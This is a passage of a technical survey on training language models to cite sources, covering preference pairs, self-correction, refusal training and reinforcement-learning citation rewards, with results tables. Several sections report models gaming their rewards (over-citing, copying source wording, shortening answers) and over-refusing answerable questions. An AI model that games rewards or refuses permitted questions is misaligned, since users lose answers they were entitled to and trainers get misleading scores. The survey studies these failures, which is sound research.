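| Add a random citation | Its designer, Ada Holm, trained in Oslo [3][4][2]. |
| Remove a correct citation | Its designer, Ada Holm, trained in Oslo [3]. |
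| Replace a correct citation | Its designer, Ada Holm, trained in Oslo [3][5]. |
| Answer from irrelevant passages only | Market boats moor just below the bridge [2]. |

In the first three rows, the probability of the words before the first changed marker cancels here too, because both answers contain the same words up to that point. These pairs can teach the model which passages to cite after the sentence about Ada Holm, but not whether to write the sentence. They are also based only on whether a citation fits, whereas the SelfCite method builds its pairs by testing how much the answer depends on the cited text.

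Wang and colleagues report citation recall and precision separately. The table combines them into citation F1 and shows the scores before and after preference training:

| Model | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 citation F1 | ELI5 correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 72.5 → 78.3 | 33.7 → 45.5 | 9.4 → 8.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 79.7 → 82.4 | 41.4 → 42.1 | 9.1 → 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 → 82.9 | 40.3 → 50.3 | 7.6 → 7.4 |
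| Mistral-7B | 76.2 → 85.7 | 37.2 → 64.5 | 8.6 → 6.0 |

For LLaMA-2-7B, preference training without quotes added 5.9 points on ASQA and 11.7 on ELI5. FRONT's second stage added 6.2 and 10.8 to the same base model. The comparison is rough because the two methods used different data and started from different scores. But it suggests that preference training without quotes, which the FRONT experiment didn't test, would have improved FRONT's citations by a similar amount.

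ELI5 correctness fell for all four models. Mistral-7B gained by far the most in citations but also lost the most correctness, giving about 30% fewer of the expected facts. Training on pairs that differ only in their citations can still affect the text, because the same weights produce both. Wang and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes copied an irrelevant sentence from one passage instead of combining information from several. A copied sentence is easy to cite correctly even if it doesn't answer the question. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the models' accuracy instead rose after preference training, for example from 47.2% to 52.8% for Mistral-7B.

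TRUE both filtered the training data and graded the results, so the citation scores may be somewhat inflated. People checked 100 of the filtered examples and found that only 78% had enough evidence for the answer.

The choice of irrelevant passages also matters. In a test with scientific papers, Wang and colleagues drew the irrelevant passages from either the same broad category as the relevant papers or the same narrow subcategory. After supervised fine-tuning, citation recall on ASQA was 81.5% with the broad category and 77.2% with the narrow one. A closely related paper may sometimes support the answer, so training the model to ignore it would be a mistake in those cases.

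*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes a way to train for content and citations separately, using three rounds of DPO ordered from the easiest goal to the hardest. The first rewards the model for using the document that contains the answer, the second for ignoring irrelevant documents, and the third for citing correctly. To prepare the earlier supervised examples, a program checks the citations and, if they fail, searches every combination of documents (31 for five documents) for one that works.

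### Pairs of single sentences

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) built their preference pairs one sentence at a time in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*. Their method, APO (Automatic Preference Optimization), first fine-tunes LLaMA-2-13B on 6,330 cited answers from existing datasets. That model then answers new questions, and another model, Self-RAG, labels which passages are relevant and which sentences they support.

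The fine-tuned model then writes two versions of each sentence. It writes the chosen version from the supporting passages. For the rejected version, it either follows an instruction to make a particular mistake or works from irrelevant passages. This produced 95,263 pairs. In the bridge example, the rejected sentences could be:

| Error | Rejected sentence |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | It carried trams until 1960 [1]. |
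| Mistaken synthesis, which mixes up facts from several passages | Ada Holm designed a bridge in Oslo [3][4]. |
| Omission | It opened in June [1]. |
| Irrelevant source | Market boats moor just below it [2]. |

The last sentence has full support from passage 2 but says nothing about the bridge's history. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the two versions of sentence $i$, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(s_c \mid s_{<i}) - \Delta(s_r \mid s_{<i})]\big),$$

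where $s_{<i}$ stands for the earlier sentences. Both versions follow the same earlier sentences, so the comparison concerns only the new one. At regular intervals, Li and colleagues also returned to the original supervised examples, to keep the model from overfitting to the artificial pairs.

Preference training raised citation F1 from 63.5 to 71.2 on ASQA and from 18.2 to 25.2 on ELI5. It also raised the share of expected facts on ASQA from 36.6% to 40.5%. Part of the citation gain may come from a later step, in which a program copies citations to each uncited sentence from the next cited one without checking whether they fit.

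Li and colleagues included a control that FRONT lacks: a model trained to imitate the chosen sentences without seeing the rejected ones. On ASQA, its citation F1 fell to 61.4 and its share of expected facts to 29.0%. Imitating good sentences made the model worse there, so the comparison with rejected sentences was essential. On ELI5, however, imitation gave a citation F1 of 32.5, compared with 25.2 from preference training, though its correctness fell from 13.0 to 10.6. Li and colleagues conclude that preference training beats imitation, but for citations this holds only on ASQA.

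They also removed parts of the method to see what mattered on ASQA:

| Version | Expected facts | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.5% | 71.2 |
| Without fabrication pairs | 40.4% | 67.3 |
| Without mistaken-synthesis pairs | 40.2% | 71.2 |
| Without omission pairs | 39.1% | 70.4 |
| Comparing whole answers instead of sentences | 38.9% | 67.1 |

Fabrication pairs helped citations most, and omission pairs helped completeness most. The choice of preference algorithm made little difference. Three alternatives to DPO all gave a citation F1 between 70.5 and 70.9.

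Fabrication was still the most common problem after training. Li and colleagues examined 50 answers that TRUE had marked as faulty and classed 48% of the errors as fabrications. Some arose because a passage broke off mid-sentence and the model tried to complete it.

The improvement also depended on the form of the passages. With full passages on ASQA, the trained model's citation F1 was 71.2, compared with 55.8 for Meta's chat version of LLaMA-2-13B. With short snippets instead, the trained model scored 54.5 and the chat model 54.6. The trained model seems to have learned partly to cite and partly to handle the kind of input it saw in training.

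DPO can also teach preferences that have little to do with whether a source supports the answer. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) reports training five models on 1,206 pairs reflecting people's citation preferences. The models' agreement with those preferences rose by 5.76% on average and by 11.8% for the smallest model.

### Correcting single citations

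A model can also learn to correct its own mistakes. In *FineRef* (2026), Peng, Zhang and colleagues trained models to write a cited answer, label the error in each citation, and then write a corrected answer. This training uses the faulty answer as a draft to improve rather than as a rejected alternative.

Two small models assign the labels. AlignScore checks whether the cited passage supports the sentence. If it doesn't, the label is "mismatch". If it does, a search model checks whether the passage is relevant to the question, and if it isn't, the label is "irrelevance". All other citations count as correct. In the bridge answer, citation [2] for the opening date would be a mismatch, and the citation in "Market boats moor just below it [2]" would be an irrelevance.

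AlignScore checks each passage separately, so both correct citations for Ada Holm's training could get the label "mismatch". Two people checked the labels for 400 test examples and found over 90% of the labels accurate, but Peng and colleagues don't report separate figures for statements that need several passages.

GPT-4o writes the first corrections from these labels. A correction enters the training data only if its citations and content are each good enough and better than the draft's. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, the model generates more of its own. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for accurate labels, good answers, and corrections that are at least as good as the draft.

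On ASQA, MistralOrca-7B trained this way had a citation F1 of 84.9 and included 43.1% of the expected facts. The method by Aly and colleagues, which trains on a model's own filtered answers, reached 81.5 and 41.7% with the same base model. On ELI5, FineRef scored 76.3 for citations and 21.4 for correctness, compared with 73.1 and 18.4 for the method by Aly and colleagues. Citations improved without a loss of facts, perhaps because every correction in the training data had to improve both.

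The advantage came from the correction step. The model's drafts on ASQA had a citation F1 of only 77.4, below that of Aly and colleagues' model, and the corrections raised it to 84.7. FineRef must therefore write each answer twice, with the labels in between. Training without the labels reduced citation F1 from 85.2 to 79.4 and the share of expected facts from 43.4% to 38.2%. Leaving out only the "irrelevance" label reduced them to 82.1 and 39.9%.

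### Refusing when the sources lack the answer

FRONT's training data contains answers to every question, so the model has no examples of refusing. GopherCite withheld answers that its reward model scored poorly. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduces Trust-Align, which instead trains the model itself to write refusals.

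Suppose someone asks when the Kelda Bridge opened, but the search finds only passages 2 and 5, and neither gives the date. The chosen answer would be an apology saying that the search results don't contain the answer. The rejected answer could be "It opened in 1932 [2]". The date is true, and the model may have learned it in its original training, but passage 2 doesn't support it.

To build such pairs, Song and colleagues took about 10,000 questions from the training sets of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 and combined them with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages, which gave about 70,000 inputs. A question counts as answerable if the passages support at least one claim from its reference answer. Because a passage can contain the same words as the reference answer without supporting it, TRUE checks each match. For example, the reference answer to how many state parks Virginia has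 is 38. One passage contains that number, but it refers to 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail, and TRUE correctly finds no support.

For answerable questions, GPT-4 combined the supported claims and their citations into a chosen answer. The rejected answers came from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, which made at least one error on 40,985 of the inputs:

| Error | Answers affected |
|---|---|
| Missing expected claims | 14,783 |
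| Answering when it should refuse | 13,067 |
| Unnecessary citations | 12,656 |
| Citations that don't support the statement | 9,592 |
| Refusing when it should answer | 8,786 |

An answer can have several errors. Song and colleagues ranked the faulty answers by severity and used the worst half, about 19,000, for DPO.

The results for Llama-3-8B compare a retrained version of FRONT, supervised fine-tuning alone, and Trust-Align with DPO:

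| Questions | Measure | FRONT | Supervised only | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (64.3% answerable) | Questions answered | 99.1% | 69.0% | 56.4% |
| ASQA | Citation F1 | 66.1 | 81.0 | 88.3 |
| QAMPARI (29.5% answerable) | Questions answered | 100.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| QAMPARI | Citation F1 | 20.4 | 48.0 | 58.8 |
| ELI5 (20.7% answerable) | Questions answered | 99.5% | 23.6% | 15.5% |
| ELI5 | Citation F1 | 44.7 | 46.9 | 50.2 |

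FRONT answered nearly everything, even on ELI5, where only a fifth of the questions were answerable. Supervised fine-tuning was enough to teach the model to refuse. DPO then improved the citations further, but it also made the model refuse too often. On ASQA, the model answered 56.4% of the questions although 64.3% were answerable, so it must have refused at least 12% of the answerable ones. On ELI5, the same calculation gives at least 25%. The true figures are higher if the model also answered some unanswerable questions.

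Refusing also affects citation scores, because they cover only the questions that a model answers. A model that refuses the questions with the weakest evidence can raise its average without getting better at citing. When Song and colleagues removed all unanswerable questions from the training data, Llama-3-8B answered every question on ASQA, and its citation F1 was 81.4 instead of 88.3. Some of that difference probably arises because the model no longer skipped the hard questions.

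It is unclear how much the different error types matter. For LLaMA-2-7B on ASQA, citation F1 fell from 83.9 to 81.5 when the pairs with citation errors were removed, to 81.2 when those with missing claims were removed, and to 81.9 when those with refusal errors were removed. If each type of pair taught a separate skill, removing the pairs with citation errors should have lowered citation F1 the most. The model may simply benefit from more pairs of any kind.

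Prompting is a less reliable way to get refusals. When Song and colleagues prompted untrained models with worked examples, Llama-3-8B answered 1.5% of the ASQA questions and Qwen-2.5-7B answered 92.1%.

To rank models, Song and colleagues use Trust-Score, the average of three F1 scores. One covers citations. Another covers correctness, counting only facts that the passages contain. The third covers refusals, and is itself the average of an F1 for answering the right questions and an F1 for refusing the right ones. If a share $p$ of the questions is answerable, a model that answers everything has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1 for answering, and scores 0 for refusing. Its refusal score is therefore

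$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2p}{1+p} + 0\right) = \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

On ASQA, $p$ is 0.643 and the score is 0.39.

On ExpertQA, a set of expert questions that wasn't part of the training data, a FRONT model that answered everything got a refusal score of 0.239. By the formula, this means that about 31% of the questions were answerable. Llama-3-8B with Trust-Align answered only 16.4% of all the questions, so it refused at least 48% of the answerable ones. A prompted GPT-4 answered 72.2%, so at least 41% of all the questions got an answer that the passages couldn't support. These two models had almost identical Trust-Scores, 54.9 and 54.7. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 7.2% after Trust-Align, refusing at least 77% of the answerable questions. Its Trust-Score was still 49.0, higher than the 40.5 of the FRONT version, which answered 83.4%.

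## Reinforcement learning with rewards for citations

Unlike preference optimisation, reinforcement learning needs no prepared pairs of answers, but trainers have to decide what to score. WebGPT and GopherCite gave each answer a single score. Later methods also reward individual statements, individual citations, or the passages the model selects before answering.

### Rewards for sentences and citations

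Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned ALCE's three scores into rewards. (They are a different team from the one that developed FRONT.) They first fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on cited answers from ChatGPT, because the original model rarely cites anything. During reinforcement learning, the model receives each reward at a particular point in the text:

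| Reward | Amount | Where the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.2 for each expected fact in the answer, −0.2 for each missing one | End of the answer |
| Citation recall | +0.2 if the citations fully support the sentence, −0.2 if not | End of the sentence |
| Citation precision | +0.2 if the citation contributes to the support, −0.2 if not | Closing bracket of the citation |

The original bridge answer was: "It opened in 1932 [1][2]. Its designer, Ada Holm, trained in Oslo [3][4]. It was the longest in the country [5]." If the reference answer contains two facts, the year and the designer's name, this answer earns 0.4 for correctness. Its sentences earn 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, and its citations earn 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, for a total of 0.8. A single score of 0.8 at the end would not show that citation [2] and the last sentence were mistakes, whereas separate rewards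 place a penalty directly after each mistake.

Huang and colleagues also used the rewards to choose examples for further fine-tuning. When each answer gets a single score, the model writes 16 answers and learns from the best one. With separate rewards, it builds an answer sentence by sentence, writing two continuations for each of eight partial answers and keeping the best eight of the 16 results.

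The table gives citation F1, calculated from the published recall and precision. The model scored 71.2 on ASQA and 47.6 on ELI5 before this training, and ChatGPT scored 72.8 and 49.2.

| Training | ASQA, one score | ASQA, separate rewards | ELI5, one score | ELI5, separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 72.8 | 74.3 | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the best answers | 71.5 | 75.5 | 51.4 | 56.8 |
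| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 77.1 | 53.0 | 60.5 |

Separate rewards did better in all six comparisons, but with reinforcement learning alone the advantage was only 1.5 points on ASQA and 0.7 on ELI5. Most of the benefit came from the sentence-by-sentence search, which finds better examples to learn from. The same entailment model computed both the rewards and the test scores, which may exaggerate the improvement.

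Training needs to reward both correctness and citations. On QAMPARI, where answers are lists, the model trained with both found 17.5% of the expected items and had a citation recall of 20.6%. With citation rewards alone, it found only 12.6% of the items. With the correctness reward alone, it found 23.1%, but citation recall fell to 16.0%.

Huang and colleagues also tested the model on ExpertQA, which was not in the training data. The rewards raised the share of supported sentences from 51.3% to 66.1%, compared with 59.4% for training with one score. But the share of true claims hardly changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%.

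### Rewards for choosing the right passages

A model must find the evidence in a long document before it can cite it. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) argue in *LongRLVR* that rewarding only the final answer teaches this skill very slowly. They divided documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens into numbered chunks. The model first lists the chunks it needs and then answers the question.

They trained with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which most recent methods use. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the others:

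$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If every answer gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers per question. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, all eight answers will be wrong about 92% of the time.

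The problem remains even when some answers are right, because one chunk may be useless without the others. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model selects chunk $j$, and $s_j$ the internal score that controls this probability. Chen and colleagues show that the expected answer reward changes with $s_j$ at the rate

$$p_j(1-p_j)\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid j \text{ selected}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid j \text{ not selected}]\big).$$

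Suppose a question needs four chunks, the model selects each with an independent probability of 0.1, and it earns a reward of 1 only if it selects all four and so answers correctly. Selecting one needed chunk then affects the reward only if the model also selects the other three, which has a probability of 0.001. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to that chunk's selection logit is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.00009$, so training barely increases the chance of selecting it. Giving a separate reward of 0.25 for each needed chunk would add $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.0225$ to the gradient, which is 250 times as much.

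LongRLVR therefore adds a context reward to the reward for the answer:

$$r_{\text{ctx}} = \eta F + (1-\eta)\, r\, F.$$

Here $r$ is the answer reward, taken here as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $F$ measures how well the selected chunks match the needed ones, and $\eta$ is the share of the reward that doesn't depend on the answer. For example, let $\eta = 0.2$ and $F = 0.5$. If the answer is right, the context reward is

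$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5.$$

If the answer is wrong, only the first part remains, and the reward is 0.1. The model gets a small reward for finding evidence even when it answers wrongly, but it gets most of the reward only when it also answers correctly. Including the answer reward, the total is 1.5 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one.

Chen and colleagues used $\eta = 0.1$, which worked better than 0 or 1. For $F$ they used a score that gives recall more weight than precision:

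$$F = \frac{5PR}{4P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of selected chunks that are needed and $R$ is the share of needed chunks that the model selected. If a question about Ada Holm's training needs passages 3 and 4 and the model selects 2 and 3, both $P$ and $R$ are one half, and so is $F$.

This reward requires knowing which chunks each question needs. Chen and colleagues had a large Qwen3 model write questions about 46,000 documents, identify the chunks needed to answer them, and rate the resulting examples. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.6 on LongBench v2 after training on the best-rated question for each document, but 34.8 after training on the worst-rated.

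The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions about long documents:

| Model | Training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8 | 30.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer reward only | 67.8 | 32.4 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With context reward | 80.3 | 36.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 65.0 | 33.0 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer reward only | 66.9 | 32.4 | 69.3 |
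| Qwen2.5-7B | With context reward | 78.7 | 38.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 75.2 | 40.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Answer reward only | 73.2 | 39.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | With context reward | 88.9 | 46.5 | 78.4 |

The answer reward alone did little, and it made the largest model slightly worse on all three tests. The context reward improved every score. Rewarding only the choice of chunks wasn't enough either. It made Qwen2.5-7B good at finding evidence, but the model's LongBench v2 score rose and then fell.

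These results strongly suggest that rewarding a model for providing evidence helps it answer correctly. They are less informative about citations, because the model lists chunks for the whole answer rather than for each statement. A reader would still have to work out which chunk supports which statement.

### Rewards for the type of support

GenProve, the method by Wei and colleagues, rewards links to single source sentences, each labelled as quotation, compression or inference. Supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches this format. GRPO then uses a weighted sum of two rewards, which compare the model's answer with a reference answer:

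- The similarity reward takes each sentence in the model's answer and finds the reference sentence closest in meaning. If the two are close enough, the reward is their word overlap. The result is an average over the model's sentences.
- The provenance reward takes each reference sentence and finds the closest sentence in the model's answer. If the two are close enough, the reward is the F1 score of the links. The result is an average over the reference sentences.

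Suppose the reference links the sentence about Ada Holm's training to passages 3 and 4 and labels both links as inference. If the model cites both passages but labels the second link as a quotation, only the first link counts as correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

Because the two rewards are averaged differently, an answer with a single good sentence can earn the full similarity reward but gets no provenance reward for the reference sentences it leaves out. This probably explains why the answers became much less similar to the references when Wei and colleagues rewarded only similarity. Word overlap, measured by ROUGE-L, was 36.9 instead of 57.3. The model may have learned to write only what it could match easily.

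A language model rated the answers and links from 0 to 5:

| Model | Text | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 4.02 | 3.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with GenProve | 3.98 | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| GLM-4.5, prompted | 4.29 | 4.13 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 4.14 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |

Most models could trace a quotation to its source, but all of them traced inferences badly. Training tripled the rating for inference, but the result was still less than a third of the rating for quotation. Inferences are harder partly because, unlike quotations, they may share almost no wording with the source and may depend on several sentences. Quotations are also the most common type in the data, so a model that labels nearly everything a quotation will do well on them at the expense of the other types.

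The improvement over the prompted model came from the links. The judge rated the text 4.02 before training and 3.98 after, and the overall rating of 3.14 averages the text rating with four ratings of the links.

### Rewards for research reports

Research agents search many times and then write a long report that has no short reference answer. Trainers can instead grade the report with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge scores one by one. DR Tulu, an open research agent with 8 billion parameters, was trained this way in 2025. Its rubrics were based on search results and updated as the model produced new reports.

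In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) collect evidence before writing each research task. A language model divides a topic into narrower and narrower questions and finds documents for each. It then picks about five of the narrowest questions and writes one research task that covers them, with a rubric of about seven criteria. Each factual criterion comes with passages that the judge can compare with the report.

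To test the rubrics, Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each. A judge using the DeepRubric criteria preferred the original in 93.9% of cases. This fell to 86.8% when the judge used criteria written after the question, using search results. After 75 training steps, models trained with DeepRubric criteria averaged 67.1 on three benchmarks. Models trained on the same questions averaged 63.3 with rubrics written from the question and search results, and 64.8 with rubrics written from the question alone.

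The rubric provides half of the total reward. Citations and the output format provide 20% each, and using the search tools enough provides 10%. Zhu and colleagues adapted the citation reward from DR Tulu:

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\, F_1 + 0.4\, R_{\text{format}}.$$

To calculate $F_1$, a program divides the report into claims. For each cited claim, a language model gives a recall of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. It also gives a precision of 1 if the cited text contains relevant information and 0 if it doesn't. An uncited claim gets a recall of 0 if it needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't, as with a sentence that only introduces the next point. This avoids the weakness in Qian and colleagues' version of recall, which ignores a fabricated sentence that has no citation. $F_1$ is the average over all claims.

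The format part covers things a program can check:

$$R_{\text{format}} = Q\,(0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n).$$

$Q$ is the share of citations that point to a real search result, multiplied by the share of cited claims that aren't trivially short. The value $d$ measures how evenly the citations are spread through the report. The value $n$ is the number of different valid sources divided by six, capped at 1.

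Suppose a report makes three claims, and the judge finds full support for two and partial support for one. The first two each have an $F_1$ of 1. The third has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1, so its $F_1$ is 0.67. The average $F_1$ is 0.89. If the format is perfect, the citation reward is $0.6 \times 0.89 + 0.4 = 0.93$. A report with perfect formatting whose citations support nothing would still get a citation reward of 0.4, but this adds only 0.08 to the total reward.

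The table shows citation scores on AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2, a set of questions about scientific literature. All the models are versions of Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with search | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DeepRubric, supervised fine-tuning | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric, 75 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| DeepRubric, 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |
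| DR Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Much of DeepRubric's improvement came from supervised fine-tuning on only 200 examples written by GPT-5.1. Reinforcement learning then added 7.6 points of precision and 10.8 of recall. The benchmark uses a different judge from the one that supplied the rewards, so the gains aren't limited to the judge used in training. But Zhu and colleagues used the same citation reward for every model they compared in their rubric experiments, so those experiments don't show how much that reward contributed.

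DR Tulu shows that longer training doesn't always improve citations. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, its average over three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 68.2, while both citation scores fell. DeepRubric reached a similar average, 68.3, with about 750 GPU hours of training, compared with 9,700 for DR Tulu. In a blind comparison of 30 pairs of reports, people preferred DeepRubric's citations in 11 cases and DR Tulu's in 7, and had no preference in 12, but 30 pairs are too few to show a real difference.

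### Too many citations

If a reward depends only on whether the citations support a statement, the model can improve its chances of earning it by citing more passages. Rewarding precision as well should discourage this. Huang and colleagues used separate rewards to raise citation precision on ASQA from 68.0% to 76.3%, compared with 69.4% when they used one score per answer. However, in 30 answers they examined from the trained model, unnecessary citations still made up 32% of the citation errors.

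LongRLVR's score is more tolerant because it favours recall. In the bridge example, where the question needs passages 3 and 4, selecting only passage 3 gives an $F$ of 0.56, while selecting all five gives 0.77. Selecting everything scores well here because there are few passages. If a document has 64 chunks and the question needs two, selecting all 64 gives only 0.14. Chen and colleagues found that weighting recall more heavily made the answers worse, which they attribute to the extra irrelevant text.

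DeepRubric's format reward gives only a weak incentive to use more sources. Going from one source to six adds about 0.013 to the total reward, and further sources add nothing.

A program can also set limits directly. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to review scientific papers and cite related work. The model loses reward if it cites each source more than 3.5 times on average, lists a source twice, or gives references that don't match the citations in the text. It should normally list two to five sources. It also loses a full point if even one reference is missing from its search log, which penalizes invented papers.

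After training, the score for citation form rose from −0.93 to 0.79, and the score for references found in the log rose from −0.82 to 0.86. These scores use the same rules as the reward, so they show that the model learned to follow the rules. They don't separate the effect of the limit on citations from that of the other rules. The rules also don't test whether a cited paper supports the claim, so a review could cite a real paper from the log for a claim that the paper never makes.

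### Copying the source

Huang and colleagues noticed that their model's answers stayed closer to the wording of the passages after training. Copying a sentence is the safest way to write a supported one, but the model still made mistakes, and 63% of the remaining citation errors came from misreading the passages or combining them wrongly.

A correctness reward gives a model no reason to copy irrelevant text, but copying a relevant sentence can still earn a reward. Rubrics can discourage copying further, because some criteria require more than a copied sentence will usually provide. About 42% of DeepRubric's criteria require reasoning, such as a comparison or a conclusion. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the rubrics improved the reports, but not whether they reduced copying. A penalty for long stretches of text shared with the source, with an exception for marked quotes, would be a more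 direct remedy, but none of these studies tested one.

### Short, safe answers

A model can also avoid unsupported statements by making fewer statements. Suppose each statement has a 95% chance of being supported, and the model earns a reward only if all of them are. It would earn the reward 81% of the time with four statements and 66% of the time with eight.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. Their main reward for long answers was 1 if every claim had support and 0 otherwise. On questions about a supplied document, the share of fully supported answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 47.1% to 79.4%, but the average number of claims fell from 8.5 to 4.2. The published accuracy of the claims implies that the average answer lost about one unsupported claim (from 1.4 to 0.3) and about three supported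 ones (from 7.1 to 3.9).

This happened even though the reward already included a penalty of up to 0.2 for answers with little information. Wang and colleagues tried two alternatives:

- They rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the untrained model's answer. The number of claims hardly rose, perhaps because the judge preferred short, accurate answers to long ones with errors.
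- They rewarded the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer. The answers became longer, but this version was the least accurate on all three tests of long answers.

Both alternatives encourage length or detail in general, and neither specifies what an answer is missing. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) later used a separate rubric for each question. Two language models independently list the information a good answer should contain, and a third merges the lists. Some points are required and others optional. The coverage score $C$ is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer includes. Once the answer includes all of them, optional points can add at most 0.2.

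A simple reward for both support and coverage is $0.5G + 0.5C$, where $G$ is 1 if the answer contains no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is the fraction of required points the answer covers. Suppose a question has five required points. A short answer that covers one of them and is certain to be fully supported earns $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. A longer answer that covers four earns 0.9 if every sentence is supported and 0.4 otherwise. If $q$ is the probability that the longer answer is fully supported, its expected reward is $0.4 + 0.5q$, which is higher than the short answer's reward when $q$ is above 0.4. If the reward were $G$ alone, the longer answer would never earn more than the short one.

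Wang and colleagues trained two models and tested them on questions with and without documents. A sentence counts as supported if the document backs it or, if there is no document, reliable general knowledge does.

| Model | Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (untrained) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
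| Qwen3-4B | Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Support and rubric | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None (untrained) | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Rubric only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Support and rubric | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 |

Rewarding only support made the answers less complete, and rewarding only the rubric made them less reliable. Rewarding both made the answers more complete and more reliable than the untrained model's. With the combined reward, the DeepSeek model kept almost all the support it had gained from the stricter reward, while Qwen3-4B lost most of its gain.

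Wang and colleagues prefer a third version, which also gives a small reward for answers that a judge rates above the untrained model's. This version did better on creative writing, but it reduced the DeepSeek model's share of fully supported answers to 38.2%. The coverage scores may overstate how well all the rubric methods work, because the same process produced the rubrics for training and testing.

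Neither study trained models to cite, but the same incentive exists for citations because citation recall and precision are averages over whatever the model writes. A one-sentence answer with one good citation therefore gets a perfect score on both.

### Refusal

A refusal is the shortest answer that earns a perfect reward for support, because it makes no factual claims. In the 2025 study, the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of a set of difficult questions that called for long answers and came without a document. Some of these refusals were probably justified, since the model often didn't know enough to answer.

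One remedy is to reward a refusal less than a correct answer. For short questions, Wang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that maximises this reward should answer whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. They tested Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose training portion they had used, and on the harder SimpleQA:

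| Questions | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.7% → 45.4% | 65.9% → 28.9% |
| SimpleQA | 2.7% → 1.8% | 70.6% → 13.0% |

On TriviaQA, the model gave more correct answers even though it left about a quarter of the questions unanswered. On SimpleQA, it left about 85% unanswered and lost a third of its few correct answers, but avoided most of its wrong ones.

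The refusals also depended on the prompt. In another experiment, only half of Wang and colleagues' training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" where appropriate. When they left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions.

For long answers, a rubric discourages refusal, because a refusal covers none of the required points. But the combined reward in *From Refuse to Richness* still gives a refusal 0.5 for containing nothing unsupported, more than the 0.4 for an answer that covers every required point but has one unsupported sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore also give a fixed penalty to answers too short to judge, which applies to a bare "I don't know" but not to a longer refusal. DeepRubric's weights favor refusal less. A refusal needs no citations, so it could get full marks for $F_1$, but $F_1$ makes up only 0.12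 of the total reward. The refusal would earn nothing from the rubric, which makes up 0.5.

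## Whether the model used the source it cites

The citation rewards described so far check whether a passage supports a statement. A model can earn them by answering from memory and then finding a passage that agrees. The finished text looks the same whether or not the model used the passage to form its answer, so researchers have to experiment on the model to find out.

### A definition of citation faithfulness

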